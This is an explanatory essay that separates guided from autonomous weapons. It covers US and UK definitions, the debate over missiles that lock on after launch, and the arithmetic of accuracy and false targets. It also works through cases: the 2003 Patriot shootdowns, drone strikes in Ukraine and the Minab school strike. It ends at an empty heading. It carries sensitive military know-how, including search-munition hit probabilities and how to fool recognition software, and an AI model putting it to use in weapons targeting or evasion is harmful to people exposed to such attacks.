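# Guided weapons, autonomous weapons and the link between orders and actions

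## What is the difference between a guided weapon and an autonomous one?

A guided weapon is a bomb, missile, shell or torpedo that corrects its course after launch to hit a target that a person has chosen. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used guided weapons since the Second World War and now treat them as ordinary equipment. Autonomous weapons are less common. They include defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react, and a few munitions that fly over an area and search it for targets.

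Guided and autonomous weapons both carry sensors and computers, and both may travel the last miles to the target without a human steering them. They differ in how much the order to attack specifies. An order to use a guided weapon names a particular target, such as a bridge, while an order to use an autonomous weapon specifies a kind of object, a place and a length of time, and the particular object it destroys depends on what its sensors detect there. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that orders to an autonomous weapon influence its actions without determining them, so at some point it becomes unfair to hold its commander responsible for what it does. Other writers expect weapons that choose their own targets to be more reliable and morally better than guided ones. It takes some work to establish which weapons these claims apply to.

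### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps, which soldiers sometimes call the kill chain: finding an object, identifying it, selecting it for attack, launching a weapon, guiding the weapon in, and setting off the warhead. Machines now do nearly all of these steps in at least some weapons. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for a Washington think tank, argues that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without saying which task it performs alone. The table applies that advice to five weapons. It leaves out the launch and the detonation because a person launches all five weapons and a fuze sets off the warhead in each. The last column shows what each weapon ends up hitting.

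| Weapon | Finds and identifies the target | Selects it | Guides the weapon in | What it hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | Aircrew or troops on the ground | The person pointing the laser | The bomb, steering to a spot that a person keeps on the target | Whatever the spot rests on |
| Satellite-guided bomb | Aircrew, troops or intelligence staff | The person who settles the coordinates | The bomb, using satellite signals | Whatever stands at the coordinates |
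| Javelin anti-tank missile | The gunner, through a thermal sight | The gunner | The missile, following a stored image | The object in the image |
| Anti-radiation missile | Receivers and a computer on the aircraft, with the crew | Usually the crew | The missile, following radar transmissions | The transmitting radar |
| Munition that searches an area | The munition | The munition, within a class of targets that people set | The munition | The object that matched |

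The guided weapons in the first four rows work in different ways. With a laser-guided bomb, the person holding the laser can still steer the bomb into an empty field as it falls by moving the laser spot. A satellite-guided bomb has no sensor for the target, so if the truck that stood at the coordinates has driven off, the bomb hits the place where the truck was. The Javelin, which American soldiers fire from the shoulder, follows an image of its target. The gunner fits a frame around a tank in the sight, locks the missile's heat-sensitive camera onto it, fires, and runs for cover. Such a weapon is called fire-and-forget because it needs no guidance from its operator after launch. Scharre and Horowitz point out that projectiles have been fire-and-forget since the sling and stone, and that the ability to redirect one in flight is the recent invention.

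An anti-radiation missile homes in on the transmissions of an enemy radar, which the crew that fires it may never see. Receivers on the aircraft pick up the signal, a computer compares it with known types, and the crew picks an emitter from a display. According to Scharre and Horowitz, a pilot in air combat beyond visual range similarly has no picture of the enemy aircraft and relies on radar data, altitude, speed and the response to an electronic identification signal. A person can therefore select a target that machines have found and almost identified. The weapon still counts as guided even if the person does nothing more than select the target and launch the weapon.

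In the last row, the target is selected after launch. The Harpy, an Israeli munition dating from the early 1990s, flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives onto an enemy radar when it detects one. An ordinary anti-radiation missile also homes on radar transmissions, but its crew usually chooses which radar to attack before launching it. The people who launch a Harpy choose only the type of target and the area to search.

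Homing and target selection are therefore separate functions, and a weapon can be very good at homing without selecting targets at all. A land mine does the reverse, since it doesn't home on anything but goes off under a person no operator picked. A weapon that selects its own targets need not be more sophisticated than one that only homes on them. The mine is a simple switch, while the Javelin's tracker uses fairly clever image processing.

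"Smart weapon" usually means any precision-guided weapon, but some writers use it for a weapon that chooses among targets. *Are "precision-guided munitions" really "killer robots"?* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2014) used the phrase in the first sense when it distinguished the smart weapons of the day from killer robots. Confusing the two senses can mislead people who argue from the record of precision-guided weapons. Precision guidance let air forces aim at one building, or one floor of it, where their predecessors had carpet-bombed cities, and Horowitz and Scharre conclude that it gave people more control over the use of force. That seems right, but it is evidence about weapons that home in on a chosen target and has little bearing on weapons that choose the target themselves.

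### From the homing torpedo to LOCAAS

Homing weapons are about forty years older than missiles that search for targets. One of the first, the German navy's Zaunkönig (Wren) torpedo, ran straight for 400 metres after launch and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz liken it to a rock or an arrow with a device for correcting the aim, because submarine captains fired it at a ship they had already found. The comparison is a little generous, since the torpedo homed on the noise of any propeller, and German crews had orders to dive or fall silent after firing so that it would not hit their own submarine.

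The Bat, a glide bomb that the US Navy used against Japanese shipping in 1945, was tied more closely to the operator's choice of target than the Wren was. The operator locked the bomb's own radar onto a particular ship before release, whereas the Wren was launched before it had detected a target. The Bat then homed in on the radar echo, though it could still end up following the wrong one.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, would have been an autonomous weapon. It was a small American cruise missile designed to search 33 square miles of battlefield for tanks and similar targets. Nobody would have known at launch which tank it would hit, or whether it would find one. According to Mark Gubrud (2015), a physicist and campaigner for arms control, the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2005 amid concerns about its reliability, controllability and legality. The US Navy already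 had a version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s that searched for ships, but withdrew it in the 1990s. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find only one searching munition in active service, the Harpy.

By 2026 the list was longer, though how much longer depends on the definition. Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025. Noah Tan's July 2026 article in Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, counts it as a real autonomous weapon because it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, also from mid-2026, says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself and that Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the disagreement is probably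 about what counts as autonomy. Bondar and Mande have in mind a machine that takes a goal and works out its own route, navigation, target and method of attack, which is much more than selecting a target and hitting it.

### The official definitions

Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. Most discussions start from the one in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further input from an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which a crew can watch and stop. Air defences such as Aegis and Patriot belong to this sub-class when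 they run in their automatic modes. By Scharre and Horowitz's count, at least 30 countries had or were developing defences of this general sort in 2015.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Besides homing, it may acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided the operator still decides which targets to attack. Most guided weapons belong in this class. The directive does not cover laser-guided and wire-guided munitions, which an operator steers by hand, or mines, even though an armed mine needs no further human intervention.

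The classification then depends on the meaning of "selected" and "specific target group". The Department of Defense defines target selection as the identification of a target, or of a specific group of targets, for engagement. A specific group is a discrete one, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks" or a particular flotilla, rather than a general class or a type, such as one model of tank. Under the directive, an operator selects a target by ordering a weapon to attack those tanks on that road, but not by ordering it to attack tanks. LOCAAS and the Harpy are therefore autonomous under the directive. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, by then the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and said its purpose was clearer language.

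The definitions above are best read as those of January 2023, because it is uncertain whether they were still in force at the end of 2026. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by about September 3, and a review every year after that. No reliable public report from the following three months seems to settle whether the Pentagon issued a new text or missed the date.

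Official descriptions of the directive can also mislead. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). In common usage, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon must wait for that person's decision before attacking, and "on the loop" if the person only watches and can intervene. The 2023 text does not require anyone to be in the loop. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with limits on time and area, and sets out a procedure for senior officials to approve weapons that attack without further input from an operator.

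Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomy much more strictly. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, published in 2011 and carried over in 2017, required an autonomous system to be able to understand higher-level intent and direction, and to use that understanding and what it perceived around it to work out how to achieve what its commander wanted. A system that followed preset rules in response to its sensors was only "automated", however long it flew alone. The Harpy is automated by that standard. It doesn't understand why anyone wants a radar destroyed, and it would attack one that its commander had since found a reason to spare.

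Under the older British definition, which required a machine to understand the purpose of its orders, no country had autonomous weapons. British ministers could say that Britain had none and planned none, while American officials used the word "autonomous" for systems already at sea. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments, and in 2022 the ministry moved closer to the American wording by referring to weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The older definition marks a real difference, since a machine that understood the purpose of its orders might depart from their letter, for good reasons or bad. However, it does not help establish who chose the target, because a machine can choose a target without understanding anything.

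### The missile that switches on its seeker late

The hardest case for the American definitions is lock-on after launch, which is common. A pilot fires a missile at an aircraft too distant for the missile's seeker to detect. The missile flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker, and attacks something that fits its parameters. A person chose a target beforehand, as with a Javelin. But the missile carries no data on that particular aircraft, so it must find a target itself, as a Harpy must find a radar.

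The Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that their users rely on tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. The basket is the region the seeker can examine once it is on. Scharre and Horowitz defend this classification on the grounds that the pilot knows which aircraft the missile is for, and times and aims the shot so that nothing else will be in view when the seeker turns on. The seeker has a narrow field of view and little time to search. Nobody fires such a missile hoping it will find a target, because that would usually waste it. They also argue more generally that, since people's worries about autonomous weapons concern future machines, a definition that includes large numbers of existing ones is "almost certainly wrong".

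Gubrud disagrees with nearly all of this. He was criticizing the 2012 text, of which Scharre had been a principal author, and his main complaint is that its semi-autonomous category lets in self-targeting weapons. A weapon in that category may have every technical ability of an autonomous one except selection. But selection can take place before the weapon starts looking, and then, he writes, "it can be sent on a hunting mission". This matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the special review by senior officials that many autonomous ones must pass. Scharre and Horowitz had proposed the phrase targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged", and wanted to keep the word "decision" for people. Gubrud replied that if a human nomination is enough, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. He also thought it common sense that machines make decisions. A missile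 approaching an unknown ship computes how well the radar and infrared signals match its database, and attacks if the score passes a threshold. The threshold has to be below certainty, because otherwise the missile would never hit anything.

That last point is correct but doesn't fully support his argument. A Javelin's tracker also works by matching and can also slip from one tank to the one beside it, yet few people would say that the Javelin chose its target. The difference is how many possible targets are left for the machine to sort through after a person has aimed it. As a rough example, suppose a ship is moving at 20 knots and the missile receives no updates on its position in flight. If the flight lasts three minutes, the ship can be anywhere within one nautical mile of where it was, a circle of about 3 square nautical miles. If the flight lasts thirty minutes, the radius is ten nautical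 miles and the area about 314 square nautical miles, because the area grows with the square of the time. Suppose also that other vessels the seeker would accept as readily as the right one are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square nautical miles. The chance that the circle contains none of them is about 97 per cent for the short flight and about 4 per cent for the long one.

In the short flight, the captain selects the ship by aiming, and the seeker only makes small corrections. In the long flight, the aim leaves an average of about three wrong ships in the circle, so the missile's recognition software, whatever it is, must select which ship to hit. A radio link that sends the missile fresh positions would help. Better software would too, but only by doing on board the selection that the captain did in the short flight. A rule that tells users to maximise a probability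 without setting a minimum classifies both flights the same way. Scharre and Horowitz's defence fits the short flight well, while Gubrud's objection fits the long one.

The American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile is designed for roughly the second flight. A manufacturer's promotional video, as Gubrud describes it, shows the missile steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet, picking one ship to attack from among others nearby and planning its approach, all without contact with any person. Gubrud asked officials in December 2013 whether it was an autonomous weapon and got no answer. John Markoff of *The New York Times* later got confirmation that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Although the video is weak evidence of what the missile does in service, the classification is better evidence of how broad the semi-autonomous category can be. The classification is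 defensible under the wording of the directive, which lets the missile choose a ship within a flotilla if an officer selected that particular flotilla. Yet Scharre and Horowitz list the ship-hunting Tomahawk of the 1980s among the weapons that select their own targets. Both missiles search for ships, so if both classifications are right, the difference must lie in what somebody knew about the fleet before launch.

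Gubrud would rather drop the middle category. He would call any system that operates without further human intervention autonomous. If it does what its users intended, he writes, "It just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". Many missiles in service would then be autonomous, including every one that switches on its seeker late. He accepts this, and would have a treaty list the classes to tolerate, such as missiles that fly to coordinates and supervised defences against incoming munitions, while banning LOCAAS and the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile outright. An inspector could in principle check whether a system meets this definition, which is impossible when the definition depends on what users intended. The drawback is that the list of exceptions, rather than the definition, would determine which weapons are allowed, and each government will want its own missiles on that list.

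The two camps are closer than their language suggests. Gubrud wants no autonomous system to seek "generic target classes", and since 2023 the directive has stated that a class or type is not a specific target group. This answers one of his questions about the 2012 text, whether an operator could select a target merely by naming its type. They still disagree about weapons whose user chose a particular target but which must recognise it again later, on their own.

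In Just Security, Tan describes a version of the problem on land. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The order named a discrete group, so the swarm was semi-autonomous at launch. If the same drones, unchanged since launch, now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that anyone selected the tanks they hit. The directive gives no guidance on how closely a group must stay together to count as the same group.

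Whether a weapon is autonomous also depends on how a force uses it. Anduril, an American manufacturer, markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator merely supervising. In practice, the operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The Altius could therefore be autonomous, but its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous weapon, and a change of procedure might be enough to make it autonomous.

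Target selection may also happen outside the munition. Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's paper that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines what to strike and when can "select and engage" exactly as the directive uses the phrase, and that it will soon do so with no operator in the loop. They want the definition to cover such software explicitly. Scharre and Horowitz left room for this in 2015 by counting the sensors and the targeting process, along with the munition, as parts of the weapon system. On that reading, a satellite-guided bomb of the same model as the one in the table's second row would be part of an autonomous weapon system if its coordinates came from such software and a crew dropped it without anyone having chosen the target.

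## Are weapons that choose their own targets more reliable?

People who call a weapon reliable may mean that it hits the point they aimed at (accuracy), attacks the right object (recognition), or behaves as they expected (predictability). A weapon can have one of these qualities without the others. A satellite-guided bomb that lands exactly on last year's coordinates is accurate, but it may destroy the wrong thing. A land mine is predictable because it goes off under anything heavy enough, but it has no recognition.

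The record of precision-guided weapons is mostly evidence of accuracy. An autonomous weapon depends on recognition as well.

### Accuracy

Engineers usually state accuracy as the circular error probable, or CEP: the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the shots fall. Suppose a bomb's errors to the left or right and its errors short or long are independent, follow the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, and centre on the aim point. The chance that the bomb lands within a distance r is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). This equals one half when r is about 1.18σ, so the CEP is about 1.18σ, and putting the CEP in place of σ gives a handier formula:

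P(within r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 10 metres, half the bombs fall within 10 metres of the aim point, about 94 per cent within 20 metres and 99.8 per cent within 30.

Guided bombs are far more accurate than the bombs of the Second World War. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about 20 per cent of the bombs American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point. If those misses followed the formula, which they did only roughly, the CEP was about 540 metres, and a single bomb had about one chance in 4,000 of landing within 10 metres of its aim point. A guided bomb with a CEP of 10 metres has one chance in two of doing so.

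The formula assumes that the bomb works properly. For a CEP of 10 metres, it gives a one in 33 million chance of missing by more than 50 metres. That figure is unrealistically low, because fins stick and receivers lose their signal. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that fewer than 10 per cent of Ukraine's satellite-guided Excalibur shells were hitting their targets under Russian jamming.

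Jamming is also the best practical reason for letting a weapon do more on its own. If a drone loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, a camera and a small onboard computer can keep track of the target and finish the attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, says that machine vision had until then been used at scale in Ukraine only in this final stage, after an operator had chosen the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise describes the use of AI there as partial, helping with recognition, tracking and last-mile navigation. A drone that homes in this way is more reliable than one that crashes when it loses its link, but it is still a guided weapon.

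Autonomous weapons have one advantage of their own that looks like accuracy. A munition that searches for its target can find a truck that has moved a mile since somebody reported it, but it can also find a different truck instead.

### Recognition

Suppose a hypothetical weapon recognises 95 per cent of the tanks its sensors pass over. Its false-target rate, the share of non-targets it classifies as targets, is 2 per cent. A commander sends enough of these weapons over an area to attack everything they classify as a tank. If the area holds 5 tanks and 200 other vehicles, the weapons will attack an average of 4.75 tanks and 4 other vehicles, so only 54 per cent of the attacks will be on tanks. The table gives the results for three areas that differ only in the number of other vehicles.

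| Tanks in the area | Other vehicles | Tanks attacked, on average | Other vehicles attacked, on average | Share of attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4.75 | 0.4 | 92% |
| 5 | 200 | 4.75 | 4 | 54% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4.75 | 40 | 11% |

The software is the same in every row. Even a small error rate produces many errors when there are many harmless objects, and the commander largely determines how many there are by choosing the area and the hour. To achieve the first row's 92 per cent in the second row's traffic, engineers would have to cut the false-target rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

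They could do some of that by requiring a closer match before the weapon attacks, but a stricter threshold also rejects real tanks. If it lowers the false-target rate to 0.2 per cent and recognition to 70 per cent, then among 5 tanks and 200 other vehicles the weapons attack an average of 3.5 tanks and 0.4 other vehicles. About nine in ten attacks are on tanks, but the software misses an average of 1.5 tanks. Which setting is better depends on how much the commander needs the tanks destroyed and who is driving the other vehicles, and an engineer cannot know either in advance.

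The arithmetic gets worse for a single munition of the LOCAAS kind, because it destroys itself in its first attack and may never reach the tank. David Jacques and others at the US Air Force Institute of Technology built mathematical models of such searches in the years when LOCAAS was in development. In a simple version, one tank lies somewhere along the munition's search path, with all positions equally likely. Let d be the chance that the munition recognises the tank on reaching it, and let λ be the number of false targets it would attack on average over the whole path if it could go on attacking. The chance that it gets a fraction u of the way without wasting itself is e^(−λu). Averaging over all the places where the tank might be gives

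P(attacks the tank) = d × (1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

With 20 other vehicles on the path, λ is 0.4 and the munition attacks the tank 78 per cent of the time. With 200 other vehicles, λ is 4 and the munition attacks the tank only 23 per cent of the time, and in nearly all the remaining cases it attacks something else. Searching a bigger area therefore helps less than one might expect, because the munition is more likely to find a tank but also more likely to hit another vehicle, such as a tractor, first.

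A missile test in 1988 went wrong in this way. On December 11 a US Navy aircraft fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile, with a dummy warhead, on a test range off Hawaii. The planners expected no other ships in the range, and the Navy had warned shipping to stay away, but an Indian merchant ship, the *Jagvivek*, had strayed into it. The missile's seeker locked onto the *Jagvivek* instead of the intended target, and one sailor died.

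A gunner looking through a thermal sight also has a recognition rate and a false-target rate, and the same calculations apply. An autonomous weapon is more reliable than the gunner if both its rates are better in the same place, weather and traffic. A high score on a set of test images does not show that. People also have an advantage that the two rates leave out. A gunner who knows it is harvest time expects tractors and looks twice, which software with a fixed threshold does not do unless somebody programmed it to.

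A weapon can also match the right class of object and still hit the wrong target. Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids combatants to attack an enemy whom they should recognise as surrendering, captured or incapacitated by wounds. On radar, a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands looks much like any other tank, and an attack on it would count as a success in the table above. Conversely, some of the "other vehicles" may be carrying soldiers into battle. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assault.

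Wood mainly argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that is not in the law. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and to direct attacks only at military objectives. An attack that is expected to harm civilians can still be lawful if the attacker takes feasible precautions and the harm would not be excessive for the military gain. Wood concludes that the principle restricts when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

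The table supports Wood up to a point, since the same weapon is right 92 per cent of the time in the first area and 11 per cent in the third. But the legal allowance for civilian harm applies most easily when civilians are near a military target that the attacker means to hit. A weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank attacks the tractor itself. A commander who expects four such mistakes per search is expecting four attacks on civilian vehicles, and it is not obvious that the law allows the commander to treat them like incidental damage, such as broken windows near a barracks.

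### Predictability

Wood distinguishes the objection that autonomous weapons are unpredictable from the objection that they misidentify targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) makes the first objection in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. He writes that many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes that adapt in real time, respond to countless stimuli and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so nobody can fully predict or explain their choices in advance. He adds that the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on unpredictable systems.

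Some of this exaggerates what the software in a munition does. The study he links to for unforeseen behaviour concerned simulated players that learned hide-and-seek over a vast number of games. Recognition software in a weapon would normally stop learning before anyone loads the weapon, and a fixed program given the same image returns the same answer. But no two battlefield images are the same, and users cannot easily tell beforehand which new ones the software will get wrong.

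Commanders may still know how often the weapon errs. If it mistakes 2 per cent of non-target vehicles for targets and there are 200 of them in the search area, it will make four wrong attacks per search on average. If the errors are independent, about one search in fifty will have no wrong attacks, and about one in twenty will have eight or more. A commander could plan around these errors, much as artillery officers plan around the scatter of shells.

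However, software errors are often not independent. Suppose that the 2 per cent consists entirely of one model of combine harvester, which the program always takes for a tank. Most searches would then be free of errors, but a drone searching a village where farmers use that model would attack every one it found. Ten drones with the same software would all make this mistake, whereas ten gunners would probably disagree about at least some of the harvesters.

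Tests can narrow the uncertainty, but they require many trials. If a weapon is shown 149 vehicles that are not tanks and raises no false alarm, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its false-target rate is below 2 per cent, because a weapon with a 2 per cent rate would pass such a test slightly less than one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 vehicles without a false alarm. The result holds only for vehicles and conditions like those in the test, and the enemy has good reason to present different ones. An enemy who learns which features the software looks for can hide them or add them to worthless objects.

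The results also go out of date. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) observes that military institutions developed around hardware. They defined the rules for a piece of equipment, bought it and maintained it, but did not plan for a new sensor or software update that would let it do much more a week later. After such an update, testers may have to run the 3,000 vehicles past the camera again.

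### The Patriot in 2003

The best-documented failures in combat involve the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot crews had orders to protect troops and bases from Iraqi ballistic missiles, and they could also defend their batteries against missiles that home in on radar. The system's computer classifies each object it tracks by features such as speed, height and flight path. The crew must approve each launch unless the system is in automatic mode.

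On March 23 a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both of its crew. The British board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The criteria for that class covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although they could have been limited to the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not answer the electronic identification signal, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery was working without its full communications equipment, which was still in transit. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

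On April 2, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), officers who saw the report told the battery to bring its launchers to a ready state but did not tell it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

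The two deaths of March 23 therefore followed a person's decision, based on a machine's classification, while the Hornet was destroyed after an order to make the launchers ready, not to fire. In both cases the missiles accurately hit aircraft that had been misidentified. Official investigations support the main facts of both shootdowns, but the evidence for the order relies more on Scharre's account.

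A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in 2005. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles. Patriots engaged nine, and all nine engagements succeeded or probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same battlefield, which some 60 Patriot units were monitoring. The task force reasoned that with so many friendly aircraft crossing so many radars, even a very improbable failure could be expected to happen.

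These real figures show the same pattern as the tank table. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is a low false-target rate, about one in 20,000, but two of the eleven targets the Patriots engaged were friendly, counting the nine missiles and two aircraft together. The task force also criticised a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. A human check adds little reliability if the person checking has only a minute, sees the same screen and usually accepts what it shows.

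### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in 2024 with no human direction. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, a military unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres to a set section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then search for targets. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The order specified a place and apparently allowed attacks on anything in it, so the drones chose which soldiers and which vehicle to attack.

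The drones sent back no video. The unit later flew piloted drones over the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. The case rests on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest and was not at the test. His company has not repeated the trial, and Ukrainian military officials did not answer *New Scientist*'s questions. Officially, as Small Wars Journal notes, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

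Even if the account is entirely true, it is little evidence of how well the drones recognised targets. It omits where each of the ten drones ended up, what they flew past, and how anyone knew that these drones, on a busy front, had killed those two men. If the drones really attacked everything they saw, they did not need to tell soldiers from civilians, and whatever reliability they had came from the unit's choice of a place where it expected to find only enemies. In the table's terms, the commander had tried to reduce the column of other vehicles to zero.

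*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that one academic quoted by *New Scientist* concluded the test must have shown it was more effective to keep people in the loop. That is a reasonable guess because the company never used the mode more widely, though the legal restrictions would also explain this. Small Wars Journal notes that a weapon with no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Without such records, a force cannot work out its own error rate.

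### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. A Molniya, a cheap winged drone, exploded near a gas station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *The New York Times* reported on August 24 that the drone had been working without an operator, and many headlines then called it fully autonomous. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) said experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

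According to Meduza, the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so the experts could examine its terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed the kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. The reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

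The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone without an antenna might have been following terrain images to a fixed point. The claim that it selected a target therefore depends on the code and the Ukrainian experts who read it. Their findings fit earlier wreckage. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had described a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna before the *Times* published its story. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, which made the weapon, and no Russian account of the programming is available for comparison.

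The operators seem to have sent the drone to a particular gas station, where it was to pick out a propane tank by itself. The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station and exploded before it could do so. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the propane tanks, but people had chosen the station, and the drone had only to decide which tank to hit. The three people died because it hit a building, as a guided weapon with poor navigation might have done, and not because it chose the wrong tank.

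The deaths are therefore weak evidence about target recognition and a better example of inaccuracy. The order itself is also open to question, because a drone that reached the station and burst a propane tank would have been reliable in every sense and might have killed more people. Liability for such deaths is a separate question from which part of the weapon failed.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the Pentagon cites reports of at least 175 dead, and Iranian state media gave a toll of 182.

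The missiles did not choose the target in this strike. Reuters (2026) reported on March 11, citing two sources, that outdated targeting data might be to blame. *The New York Times* then described a preliminary finding, summarised by Crust News, that Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had fired on coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. As far as public reports show, the missiles flew where their users sent them. The strike would count as a success in calculating the Tomahawk's CEP, which measures distance from the aim point, because the missiles were aimed at the school.

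People had a chance to catch the mistake. In CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in military databases that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If so, the software correctly flagged its data as out of date, and its users overrode the warnings.

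AI may also have contributed. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI as causes. That description does not specify whether software proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only passed along the old entry. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

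The case is less well established than the Patriot shootdowns because most of it comes from unnamed officials speaking to reporters, but the parts that matter most here are consistent across the reports. In July CNN also found that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the imagery and intelligence on a strike. One official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command had restricted the findings from the interviews to a handful of officers, although sources told CNN that commanders still launching strikes could have used those findings to avoid mistakes.

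The Minab attack is a good reason not to assume that a target is right because a person chose it, but it is weaker evidence that an autonomous weapon would have done better. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the school was "clearly identifiable", so a missile with a camera and software that could tell a school from a barracks might in principle have broken off the attack. But the software would have had to give the camera image priority over a database entry that listed the building as a military site, and commanders who had already dismissed warnings about that database would have had to allow this.

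## Are weapons that choose their own targets morally better?

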